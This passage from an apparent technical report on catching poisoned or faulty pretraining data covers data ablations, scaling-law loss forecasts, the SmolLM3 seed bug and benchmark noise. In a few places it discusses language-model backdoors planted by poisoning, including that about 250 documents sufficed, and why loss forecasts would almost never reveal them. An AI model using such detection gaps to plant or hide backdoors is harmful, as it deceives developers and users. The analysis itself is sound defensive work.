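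No new source beat the control on benchmarks until Marin added FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The best mixture had 70% old data, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text. A mixture with 30% FLAN and no high-quality text did worse than the control, so testing FLAN alone would have led Marin to reject a dataset that was useful in combination with high-quality text.

Loss can also rise for reasons other than poisoning. During Marin 8B's first cooldown, which used more strictly filtered web text, the loss on the C4 part of Paloma rose sharply. A developer watching for poison could have mistaken this rise for an attack. The loss fell during the second cooldown, which used a different web collection. The Marin team suspects that text formatting caused both changes but did not investigate the rise.

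*Medical Data Anneal*, another Marin report, describes a misleadingly successful test on about 500 million tokens of medical questions and answers, repeated four times. The average score on six medical and biological subjects in MMLU rose from 59.9% to 72.1%, but the loss on medical papers hardly improved. Marin then found that one of the component datasets overlapped heavily with MMLU, and after decontamination the average was 60.3%. Leaked questions may not explain the whole drop, because scores in most subjects were still good and a large, unexplained fall in biology pulled the average down.

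Marin also noted in *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* that its earlier tests had not carefully allowed for the effect of changing the mixture partway through a run. The control run continues on familiar data, while the test run has to adapt to new data. A second control that switches to a different, trusted source would help separate the effect of the change from the effect of the new data's quality.

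### Harm that depends on the share

SmolLM3's code tests show the difficulty of choosing a share. Code visibly harmed English performance at 25% but not at 10%. If a developer tests every new source at 60%, many harmless ones will lower some score because they displace so much other text. A fairer test would compare a new mathematics shard with the same amount of mathematics from a trusted source. Both runs would then lose equal amounts of ordinary text, so any remaining gap between their scores would be better evidence of a fault in the shard.

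A high share can also require repeating a small source. A source with 5 billion tokens would have to appear six times to fill 60% of a 50-billion-token run. In *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch*, Marin compared two versions of a question-and-answer collection by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 42 billion tokens. The smaller, cleaner version had about 1.3 billion tokens and took 33 passes to fill the run, while the larger one had about 20 billion and took two. The larger version did better on every measure. A developer who tested only the clean version might have blamed its contents for harm caused by repetition.

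Raising the new source's share of the mixture beyond a certain point may add little. *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing* reports that raising filtered science text from 30% to 40% of the mixture improved science scores only slightly. If harm levels off in the same way, a test with a 30% share could detect nearly as much as one with a 60% share, with half the repetition.

### Slow effects and data that arrives later

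A short test can miss effects that build up slowly. When AI2 trained on 5 billion tokens of a synthetic Python dataset, the model's HumanEval score rose by 5.0 points over the checkpoint. With 12.5 billion tokens, it rose by 13.5. Harm could build up just as slowly. It can also follow an early advantage. When AI2 compared learning rates for OLMo 2, the higher of two rates gave a lower training loss until well past 200 billion tokens, after which the lower rate did better.

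For Olmo 3, AI2 followed promising microanneals with 100-billion-token runs on the complete candidate mixture, then fine-tuned the resulting models on instructions and tested them again. Fine-tuning before testing could also help a tester who knows the trigger find a backdoor, since the one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was much easier to see after fine-tuning.

A comparison with a control also cannot reveal a fault that affects both runs equally. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's main run because of a software error. The same error had been present in its earlier data tests on 3-billion-parameter models, but the results of those tests looked sensible.

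Even a long, careful test covers only the data in it. Suppose a source has 1,000 files of equal size, ten of them corrupt, and the developer tests a random 100. The sample has about a 35% chance of containing no corrupt files. If it contains one, only 1% of the new data in the test is bad. And if the source is a web crawl, next month's pages may come from different sites or include text planted since the test.

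Developers don't always test the final data. AI2 chose the balance of web topics for Olmo 3 using an older web collection because the new one wasn't finished, and expected the results to carry over. Marin tested reformatted versions of Wikipedia, scientific papers and question-and-answer pages, and its *Selected Experiment Reports* lists no major improvement over the control for any of them. Marin still used all three in Marin 8B's final cooldown.

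A small change in processing can also invalidate an earlier approval. AI2 tested the same instruction dataset with and without the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model scored 49.43 on GSM8K without the markers and 0 with them, mainly because it printed the markers in its answers, which made the answers unreadable to the scoring program. When AI2 kept the chat layout but wrote the markers as ordinary text, the model scored 46.02. Approval should therefore apply to the exact tokenized files that the developer tested, and a checksum can confirm that the same files reach the main run.

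## Forecasting the loss of a large run before it starts

An annealing run can show whether a shard harms a partly trained model, but not whether the full training run will reach the loss it should. A developer can rarely afford a clean run of the same size for comparison, so the baseline is usually a forecast from much smaller runs. If the finished model's held-out loss is clearly above the forecast, something has gone wrong, possibly with the data. Marin has published such forecasts before several of its large runs.

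### How small runs give a forecast

Developers mostly use scaling laws for planning, for example to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a scaling-based process for making pretraining decisions in general. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic pattern as a power law, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. Since no amount of training removes the irreducible error E, forecasters often fit the power law only to the rest of the loss:

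L(C) = E + A × (C / 10^18)^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and the small runs determine E, A and α.

In an invented example, the small runs give E = 1.8, A = 1.4 and α = 0.1. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about a fifth of the loss above 1.8. The predicted loss is 3.054 nats at 3 × 10^18 operations, 2.591 at 3 × 10^20 and 2.243 at 10^23. If a run with 10^23 operations ends at 2.263, it is 0.020 nats above the forecast, or about 2% in perplexity. That gap is a warning only if forecasts for clean runs usually have smaller errors.

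Small errors in the fit grow as it is extrapolated further. If the developer has the loss at 3 × 10^20 exactly right but estimates α as 0.098 instead of 0.100, the forecast for 10^23 is 0.005 nats too high. The choice of formula can matter much more. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page for exploring fits to some of Marin's models, offers a version of the formula without E and notes that it gives too low a loss at very large compute. In the example, a line without E through the losses at 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 gives a forecast of 2.106 for the large run, so the loss of a healthy run would be 0.14 nats above the forecast.

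### Marin's Delphi forecast

Delphi is a set of models that Marin trained to test how far such forecasts reach. The suite covers compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the models. At each of the smaller budgets, Marin trained models of several sizes, with larger models training on fewer tokens to stay within the budget. At 3 × 10^20 operations, for instance, one model had 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens, while a model with 1 billion parameters could have trained on about 50 billion. The loss is lowest at some intermediate size, and the lowest losses at successive budgets are the data points for the forecast.

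Marin published its forecast for the largest model before training it, a practice called preregistration, so nobody could adjust the forecast to fit the result. The model had 25 billion parameters, and Marin trained it on 628 billion tokens. Its final loss on Paloma was within 0.2% of the forecast, although the forecast used only about 1/300 of the compute of the full run.

A forecast like this assumes that the large run is as well tuned as the small ones. If the learning rate suits a small model but not a large one, the large run will miss its forecast even with perfect data. Marin therefore needed rules for changing the settings with scale. Its optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, keeps most weight matrices at the overall size they had at the start of training. This removes weight decay, a setting that would otherwise need tuning. Marin also lowers the learning rate for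 longer runs, in proportion to

(T₀ / T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For 628 billion tokens, this factor alone makes the learning rate about 5.2 times lower than in a run of 2.5 billion. Other parts of the rule adjust the settings for the size of the model.

Even a good rule doesn't prevent software and design faults. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists several that Marin found while preparing its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters. In about one run in ten, a calculation error occasionally made the weights of the output layer collapse. A second fault appeared only when the team raised one learning rate by a fifth, which made the largest spikes in the gradient of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) grow from about 6 to about 60 times the median. Without a penalty on very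 large output values, the loss also blew up in models that trained on many tokens for their size. Marin fixed the first two faults and kept the penalty. Any of the three could have pushed a large run's loss above its forecast and led the team to search for bad data when the data was fine.

### A preregistered loss of 2.252

Marin then forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Such a model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. This one had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for any one token, and trained on a trillion tokens with about as much compute as the largest Delphi model.

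Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the loss was within 1% of the forecast. Dial reports the same accuracy for a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and neither run had loss spikes. This accuracy is impressive for planning but rather coarse for detecting poisoned data, since 1% of a loss of 2.252 is 0.0225 nats, or 2.3% in perplexity.

Changes made during a training run can also make a forecast of its loss harder to check. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast of the model's loss on Paloma, based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. By the time the run finished on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion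 tokens, Marin had changed the data mixture twice and the sequence length twice.

Improvements to a model can hide the damage from bad data. If the improvements lower the loss by 0.03 nats and bad data raises it by 0.02, the model still beats its forecast by 0.01, and nobody has a reason to look for a fault. To detect such damage, a developer would have to make each planned change in small runs too and then revise the forecast. The training loss can't replace the forecast here. Dial notes that the 67-billion-parameter model's training loss was not directly comparable with the 129-billion-parameter model's, because its mixture contained more code.

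A forecast of the final loss is also slow to give an answer. Marin planned about 80 days of training for its largest model, and a team that waited until the end would discover a fault only after spending all the compute. Hall wrote a couple of weeks into the run that it was lining up with predictions, so some comparison is possible earlier. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tries a different approach and forecasts the end of a run from its own early losses:

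L(τ) = F + R × g(τ)

Here τ is the fraction of the run completed, F is the forecast final loss and R sets how far the loss still has to fall. The function g falls to 0 at the end of the run, and the page compares several shapes for it. If bad data arrives halfway through, the loss should rise above a curve fitted to the first half. But bad data present from the first step has already affected the points that determine the curve, so the loss could follow the curve perfectly.

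### How much poison the forecast could reveal

Suppose a developer could forecast the mixture-of-experts run as accurately as Marin forecast Delphi. An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.252 is 0.0045 nats, or 0.45% in perplexity. The table below gives the poison rate that would raise the loss by the same amount under the hypothetical law above, in which a poison rate of 10% raises perplexity by 10%. The last column gives the poison rate for an error of 1%.

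| Exponent of the law | Poison rate matching a 0.2% error | Poison rate matching a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| a = 1 | 0.45% | 2.3% |
| a = 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

With a = 1, a poison rate of 0.45% in a trillion-token run amounts to 4.5 billion tokens. Even the lowest rate in the table amounts to 200 million tokens, nearly 500 times the size of the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in other experiments. A loss forecast can therefore help detect large accidents and attempts to lower general quality, but it has almost no chance of revealing a backdoor.

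Damage as large as the usual forecast error can still go unnoticed, so these rates are not quite detection limits. If a clean run would have ended 0.0045 nats below the forecast, poison that adds 0.0045 nats makes the final loss match the forecast.

### Why one accurate forecast isn't enough

Delphi's forecast error of 0.2% is a single result and could have been lucky, so it is a poor basis for an alarm threshold. Suppose that errors for clean runs follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%. About 31% of forecasts would then be at least as accurate as Delphi's, but an alarm for runs that end more than 0.2% above their forecast would still go off for 34% of clean runs. To reduce false alarms to 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 0.82%, which is about 0.019 nats on a loss of 2.252.

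The problem doesn't depend on the bell curve. If a developer has the errors of n clean runs, and the next clean run comes from the same distribution, the chance that its error is the largest so far is

1 / (n + 1)

If a developer sets the alarm threshold at the largest forecast error from past clean runs, the expected false alarm rate is 50% with one earlier run. Lowering it to 5% takes 19 comparable clean runs. Marin trained several seeds at Delphi's larger compute budgets, which helps measure how much the loss varies between seeds. But runs that differ only in their seed share one forecast, so they don't show how often forecasts are wrong.

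Statistical software can compute a 95% interval around a forecast even when no earlier run is available to check the interval. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated losses for models of different sizes and found that standard 95% intervals covered the true results only 61% of the time beyond the range of the fit. If the misses fall equally on both sides, about 20% of clean runs would end above the interval, instead of the expected 2.5%.

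Their alternative sets some runs aside, measures the fitted law's prediction errors on them, and uses those errors to set the width of the interval. With a target of 90%, it covered 89.7% of the simulated results, but its intervals were wider. This is a more reliable way to set an alarm, but the coverage guarantee holds only if the new run resembles the ones set aside, and a run 300 times larger than any of them may not.

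The design of the small runs also matters. Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022, and Ardalani and colleagues also used it. The law gives the loss as E + A / N^α + B / D^β, where E is the irreducible error, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that many studies train all their small models on the same number of tokens per parameter. If D is always k times N, and the two exponents are nearly equal, the formula becomes

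L ≈ (A + B / k^α) / N^α + E

The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. For example, suppose two fits both have exponents of 1/3 and k = 27. One has A = 300 and B = 900, and the other has A = 500 and B = 300, so the sum is 600 in both. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens, both fits predict a loss 0.6 nats above E. If the same model is trained on 216 billion tokens, they predict losses 0.45 and 0.55 nats above E. The small runs cannot distinguish the two fits, even though these predictions differ by 0.1 nats, over 20 times the 0.0045 nats in the detection example.

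Kricheli and colleagues tested whether 24 published designs could separate the two terms, and 13 failed. One of the 13 was *DataDecide*, which used 100 tokens per parameter throughout. Most of the 13 missed the standard by less than a factor of four, so their fits are weak on this point but not useless. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs that varied model size and data more independently gave better predictions in 97.3% of comparisons.

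Delphi varied the ratio of tokens to parameters at each budget, and its largest model used about 25 tokens per parameter. SmolLM3 used almost 3,700. A developer who trains a small model for that long needs small runs with similarly high ratios, or the forecast could be wrong by more than any likely damage from poisoning. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reports that the choice of equation and the method of fitting it can also change a study's conclusions. Preregistering both with the forecast would prevent a team from explaining away a bad result by trying another equation.

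### Can anyone forecast benchmark scores?

A sufficiently accurate forecast of benchmark scores could reveal a drop in ability that the average loss hides. Researchers disagree about whether such forecasts are reliable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that each step from the model's probabilities to its final score weakened the relationship with scale. The score depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with those of a few specific wrong ones. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.35 and that of a wrong answer from 0.28 to 0.36. Its loss on the right answer would be 0.15 nats lower than the smaller model's, but it would get the question wrong.

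Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments at Apple and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the law to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K. The usual method has two steps, forecasting a loss or probability and then converting it into accuracy. They argue that forecasting accuracy directly works better because the errors of the two steps add up.

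The direct method needs small models that already score above chance, and Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Delphi's small runs couldn't meet that condition on hard benchmarks, where Marin reports that accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 operations even while the probabilities improve smoothly. Marin therefore used the two-step method for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, forecasting the probabilities from the small runs and converting them into scores using results from other developers' models.

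The optimistic result comes from a much shorter extrapolation than Delphi's 300-fold one, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. An average error of 2 points is still large for detecting poison, since even 20% gibberish didn't lower average accuracy in Ru and colleagues' experiment. A benchmark forecast could still help catch a serious failure in one subject, or a score so far above the forecast that the test has probably leaked.

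### When the small runs contain the same poison

A loss forecast can be accurate even when the data is poisoned. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes that a scaling law typically requires models that share an architecture and a training distribution. Forecasters therefore tend to sample the small runs' data from the large run's mixture. If poison is spread evenly through that mixture, the small runs have the same poison rate as the large one.

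In the earlier invented example, the clean forecast was 2.243 and the run ended at a loss of 2.263. Suppose poison caused the whole gap by raising the loss 0.02 nats at every size. If the small runs were also trained on the poison, the fitted E rises from 1.80 to 1.82 and the forecast becomes 2.263, so the developer sees no gap.

Damage that changes with scale could still leave a gap between the forecast and the actual loss, but not always in the expected direction. The large run's loss ends above the forecast if poison harms the large model more than the fitted curve allows for, but it may end below the forecast, and look unusually good, if poison harms the small models more. Halder and colleagues found that the damage depended on both model size and length of training, so either outcome is possible.

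Marin's preparation shows how much the small and large runs can have in common. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pool of 152 open datasets, most of it by volume from a few developers. Marin sorted the documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then trained just over 1,000 small models on different combinations to estimate how each group's share affects benchmark scores. These runs could reveal that one group is harmful, because some models train on more of it than others. They would be much less likely to reveal a fault spread evenly across all 200 groups, because every model would train on about the same amount of faulty data.

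To measure the damage, the developer has to fit the forecast to data trusted for reasons other than its loss, such as a known origin and a complete processing history. The small runs need far less text than the large one. The 6.7-billion-parameter Delphi model used 7 billion tokens, which is too much to read but little enough to take entirely from well-documented sources.

The trusted text also has to resemble the production mixture, because a scaling law's constants depend on the training text. A forecast fitted to encyclopedia articles and textbooks could easily be wrong for a web-trained model by much more than 0.0045 nats, even without poison. It would be better to use trusted text from the same sources in the same proportions, taken from snapshots that predate the suspect material.

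With such a copy, the developer can forecast the loss on the same clean held-out text twice, once from the trusted data and once from the production mixture. If the large run matches the production forecast but ends well above the trusted one, the fault is probably in the mixture. If it ends above both, the large run itself probably has a problem, such as a badly scaled learning rate, a software bug or files that changed after the small runs sampled them. Older snapshots differ from new ones in harmless ways, so the developer would need to compare several trusted copies from different dates to learn how large a gap is normal.

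## The SmolLM3 restart after one trillion tokens

Comparing small runs with the large run will not reveal a fault they share. Hugging Face had this problem with SmolLM3, although the fault was in the software, not the data. The loss fell normally, but after about a trillion tokens the model scored worse on benchmarks than a smaller model had at the same stage.

### A noisy loss before the main run

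Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 H100 processors. Within hours of the first launch, training slowed sharply, partly because of the dataloader, the program that reads stored text and groups it into batches. The team switched to the dataloader from SmolLM2, an earlier 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Training sped up again, but the loss became noisier. The team remembered a bug from a few years before, in which the software shuffled whole documents but not the sequences inside a batch. The replacement dataloader had a similar fault and read the sequences of each document in order. Each batch held about 576 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and a single long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch and make the loss spike. The team shuffled the stored sequences, which took about an hour, and relaunched.

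Suppose the loss on individual sequences has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The average of 576 unrelated sequences then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√576, or about 0.02 nats. If all 576 come from one file, their losses tend to be high or low together, and the standard deviation of the batch average could be almost 0.5 nats.

Shuffling also makes bad text harder to see in the training loss. A file of gibberish that fills one batch would raise that batch's loss from about 2.3 nats to 11.8. After shuffling, most of the file's 576 sequences land in different batches, and each raises its batch's loss by 0.016 nats, less than the ordinary variation of 0.02. A developer could still find the file by recording the loss on each sequence separately.

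### Behind a smaller model

For the next two days, nothing in the logs suggested a problem. Hugging Face was also comparing the benchmark scores of SmolLM3's checkpoints with those of saved SmolLM2 checkpoints. At about a trillion tokens, 9% of the planned run, SmolLM3 scored lower than SmolLM2 had at the same token count. It should have scored higher, since it had nearly twice as many parameters and what the team considered a better data mixture. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but more slowly than expected.

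An alarm triggered only by falling scores would have missed this. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, describes that kind of monitoring. The team tested checkpoints on Polish and English benchmarks and found that a decline usually meant a problem in the dataset and rarely reversed. This finding comes from the team's experience, not a controlled experiment, and it fits data that gets worse partway through a run. Bad data present from the first step could slow the rise in scores without making them fall.

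Loss per token was not comparable between the two models because SmolLM3 had a new tokenizer. Loss per byte on the same held-out text would have allowed a comparison.

### Finding the shared seed

Hugging Face had already tested SmolLM3's changes in architecture and data, so only a few untested differences from SmolLM2 remained. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which splits large weight matrices across several processors. SmolLM2 had fit on one processor, but SmolLM3 would have needed other memory-saving methods to do so. Hugging Face split it across two because this hardly slowed training.

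To find out whether the split was to blame, the team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with SmolLM3's architecture, data mixture and settings, both with and without tensor parallelism. Loss was consistently higher with tensor parallelism, and benchmark scores were lower. The team then compared the weights and found that both processors used the same random seed to set their initial weights, so the two halves of a split matrix started with matching values. The team fixed this by adding each processor's number to the seed. After that, runs with and without tensor parallelism matched in both loss and benchmark scores. The diagnosis took less than a day from when the team noticed the gap.

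A simplified layer shows why matching halves are harmful. Let x be the input and f a simple function. One processor holds the weights W₁ and V₁, and the other holds W₂ and V₂. The layer computes

output = f(xW₁)V₁ + f(xW₂)V₂

If W₁ = W₂ and V₁ = V₂, this equals 2f(xW₁)V₁, so the second half adds nothing new. Both halves also receive the same updates, so in exact arithmetic they stay identical throughout training. A 3-billion-parameter model with this fault would have roughly the capacity of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which would explain why SmolLM3 did no better than SmolLM2. Hugging Face describes only correlated initial weights and poorer convergence, so the real effect may have been milder.

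As a further check, the team used the corrected software to train two 3-billion-parameter models, one with SmolLM2's architecture and data and the other with SmolLM3's. The larger version of SmolLM2 beat the original, and the SmolLM3 version beat both. Because the two new models were the same size, comparing them could also have exposed a badly damaged data mixture. But they differed in architecture as well as data, so a better architecture could have hidden modest damage from the data.

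Hugging Face restarted training from the beginning because the fault was in the initial weights, so every checkpoint was affected. Continuing would probably have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. A developer whose data was poisoned from the first step would face the same choice, but if bad data arrives later, the checkpoints saved before it are still clean. The restart and debugging used 46,080 processor-hours, a sixth as many as the main run.

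### Why the earlier tests missed it

The data tests on 3-billion-parameter models had also used tensor parallelism, so every model in them had the fault. Suppose the fault lowers every score by F points. A comparison of mixtures A and B then gives

(S_A − F) − (S_B − F) = S_A − S_B

The test still identifies the better mixture, so the results made sense, but it cannot detect that both models are F points worse than they should be.

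The fault cancels out completely only if it harms both models equally. If it reduced their usable capacity, the tests also lost some of the benefit of running at full size.

Poison already in the baseline data cancels out in the same way. Suppose a processing bug has turned 1% of a developer's usual mixture into gibberish, along with 1% of a new shard processed by the same software. Runs with and without the shard have the same poison rate, so the test detects no harm, however much damage the gibberish does. In an annealing run, both models also start from a checkpoint already trained on the gibberish.

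If the new shard raises the poison rate, the poison already in the baseline can make the increase easier or harder to see. The table uses the invented law from earlier, in which a poison rate of 10% raises perplexity by 10%.

| Exponent of the law | Rise in perplexity from 0% to 1% poison | Rise from 1% to 2% poison |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| a = 1 | 1% | 1% |
| a = 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.3% |

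When the exponent is below 1, the first poison added does most of the damage, so adding more to an already poisoned baseline has a much smaller effect than adding it to clean data.

### A reference without the fault

The comparison with SmolLM2 worked because SmolLM2 had trained without tensor parallelism. SmolLM2 would have been a poor reference for some data faults, because both models took much of their English web text from the same two datasets, and poison in those datasets could have slowed both.

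The reference run must also be at a comparable stage of training. When SmolLM2's mathematics and programming scores fell short of their targets, Hugging Face created new datasets and added them partway through the run. Comparing later checkpoints would therefore have mixed the effects of those datasets with those of any fault in SmolLM3. A cooldown confounds the comparison in a similar way.

Hugging Face could also have fitted a scaling law to small models like its standard 1-billion-parameter test model, which ran without tensor parallelism and so did not have the fault. A forecast from that law might have shown before the launch that the 3-billion-parameter test models were performing worse than expected.

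The seed fault may have raised SmolLM3's loss by a large amount. In the two scaling laws that Ardalani and colleagues fitted to mixtures of ordinary and rewritten web text, halving the size of a 3-billion-parameter model raises its loss by 0.16 or 0.23 nats. If the fault had a similar effect, the increase was more than ten times the seed noise of 0.012 nats between two small runs. The loss curve still looked normal because the team had no curve from a fault-free run to compare it with.

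*TTrace* (2025) checks training software by comparing a model split across many processors with a trusted version on a single one. Both versions need the same inputs, so the tool turns the name of each array of numbers into a random seed, generates the full array from it, and gives each processor its own slice. Setting SmolLM3's initial weights this way would have avoided the fault, because the two processors would have received different slices.

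Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a broader set of checks that Amazon uses. Across three training frameworks and five models, they found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, meaning that training continued with no error and a falling loss. One check runs a single training step in the framework and in a separate implementation of the model, then compares the gradients:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

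Here g is the framework's gradient and g_ref is the reference gradient. The check fails if s is more than four times the larger of two noise levels, one from repeating the run and one from rounding.

If the framework uses the same code as the reference, a bug in that code affects both sets of gradients, and this check misses it. The check also starts from a released model's weights, so it would probably have missed the SmolLM3 fault, which was in the random initial weights.

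Another of Amazon's checks runs every row of several sample datasets through the framework's data software and compares the resulting tokens with an independently produced copy. This could catch a bug that garbles text during processing, but not text that an attacker poisoned beforehand, because both copies would contain the poison.

### Benchmarks that respond early

Even with a good reference run, a benchmark can't reveal a problem while both models still score at chance. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes a search for benchmarks that work early in training. The team tested 185 tasks in nine languages on 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 30 billion tokens. It looked for tasks on which scores rose steadily with training, beat random guessing, varied little between seeds, and ranked the models consistently. About half the tasks passed. Before 15 billion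 tokens, the rankings were too noisy to use.

At its average speed, the SmolLM3 run processed 30 billion tokens in about an hour and a half. Benchmarks that are informative at that stage might have revealed the fault on the first day, if the gap with SmolLM2 had already appeared.

Question format also matters, because models early in training struggle with questions that list the options as A, B, C and D. A cloze test leaves the options out of the prompt and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Hugging Face used cloze tests for its small runs and added the lettered format for the main run. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) supports this order. It compared test formats on 26 models with 2 billion parameters, in four languages, and found cloze questions and answer probabilities more informative at that size. Lettered questions and plain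 accuracy became more useful as models improved.

If a developer changes the format during a run, the old scores are no longer comparable with the new ones, and the developer has to test the reference model again. A record of its scores is not enough for this, because retesting requires the model's saved checkpoints.

Some abilities may have no good early test. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) ran Portuguese benchmarks on SmolLM3's checkpoints. Only three benchmarks, all built from Brazilian exams, gave a reasonably clear signal, and only after a lot of training. Damage limited to SmolLM3's Portuguese could therefore easily have gone unnoticed for much of the run.

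Other faults may not affect the scores at all. While turning SmolLM3 into a chat assistant, the Hugging Face team discovered by talking to the model that a processing bug had deleted every system message from the data. System messages tell an assistant how to behave in a conversation.

### Noise between checkpoints

Benchmark scores go up and down between checkpoints even when nothing is wrong. *Signal and Noise* found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. AI2 also trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. The benchmarks that varied most between checkpoints also varied most between these runs, so variation between checkpoints is a rough guide to seed noise.

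AI2 measures a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of its scores over the last checkpoints, divided by their average. The table gives this noise for two OLMo 2 models, along with the drop that equals two standard deviations of the difference in score between single checkpoints from two runs, which is 2√2 times the noise. All figures are percentages of the model's score, so a 5.9% drop takes a score of 50 to about 47.

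| Benchmark | Noise, 1.5 billion parameters | Smallest visible drop | Noise, 32 billion parameters | Smallest visible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| MMLU | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1% | 5.9% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 43% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 25.1% | 71% | 4.7% | 13% |

For the smaller model, the mathematics and programming tests could detect only a very large drop in scores. The smallest detectable drops are probably larger than calculated, because the calculation leaves out seed noise. Scores may also vary more in the middle of a run, when the learning rate is higher.

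Averaging the scores of several checkpoints reduces the noise. With k checkpoints from each run and a noise of σ, the smallest visible drop becomes

2σ × √(2/k)

if the checkpoints vary independently. With ten checkpoints, the limit for ARC Challenge in the smaller model falls from 5.9% to 1.9%. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, SmolLM3 would have produced ten in a little over an hour, so the delay is short. But averaging does not remove seed noise, because all the checkpoints of a run share its seed.

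A finer score can help more. AI2 divided the spread of scores between models by the noise. When it replaced accuracy with the model's loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, this ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP for 1-billion-parameter models.

Using more questions does not always make scores less noisy. For *Olmo 3*, AI2 replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full tests where it could, but it dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Models tended to swing between favouring yes and favouring no, and more questions would not fix that. In *Signal and Noise*, 300 questions from an easier science test gave less noisy scores than a machine-generated test with about 30,000.

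A benchmark can also give steady scores without being sensitive to damage. Hugging Face divided the average score by the variation between seeds, so a test with an average of 90 and a variation of 1 gets a high ratio of 90. But the test would not detect poisoned data if a model trained on that data also scored 90.

A developer can find out what a check detects by triggering it deliberately. Wen and colleagues do this for software checks whose tolerance might hide a fault, by planting the fault in a copy of the input and requiring the check to catch it. For pretraining data, the developer could continue training two copies of a checkpoint, add a known amount of bad text to the data for one, and increase that amount until the evaluation curves differ by more than the noise.

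## The Marin 32B shuffling and contamination faults

Clean text can still harm training if the model sees it in a bad order. Bloomberg suspected this while training the 50-billion-parameter finance model described in *BloombergGPT* (2023). For the first run, the team sorted its financial documents by month, starting in 2007, because it wanted newer facts to override older ones. The held-out text came from 2022, so the team expected a large gap between training loss and held-out loss while the model was training on the oldest documents.

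The team became worried a week into the run, when both curves had flattened. Held-out loss had improved very little between updates 15,000 and 20,000 and almost not at all after that. The gap might have closed as the training text approached 2022, but until then it could have hidden other problems. The team shuffled the data and started again, and held-out loss improved much faster. Bloomberg couldn't tell whether the date order had caused the stall, because it later found a bug in its weight decay that might also explain it. Training on text in a deliberate order can also help. In three comparisons in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models trained on text sorted by difficulty did better than models trained on the same text in random order.

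In a later Bloomberg run, whether the model appeared to be improving depended on the held-out text. Over 17,700 updates, perplexity rose from 8.30 to 8.35 on text from July 2022, but fell from 8.43 to 8.38 on a set taken from shuffled training data that the model hadn't reached yet. Each change is about 0.006 nats. The MMLU score fell from 38.8 to 37.0, consistent with the result on the newer July 2022 text. Bloomberg tried several times to get the model learning again, then stopped training with 77% of its data used.

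### A shift in the training loss alone

The evidence for an ordering fault is stronger in Marin 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Marin trained in 2025. One person kept the run going on most days, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

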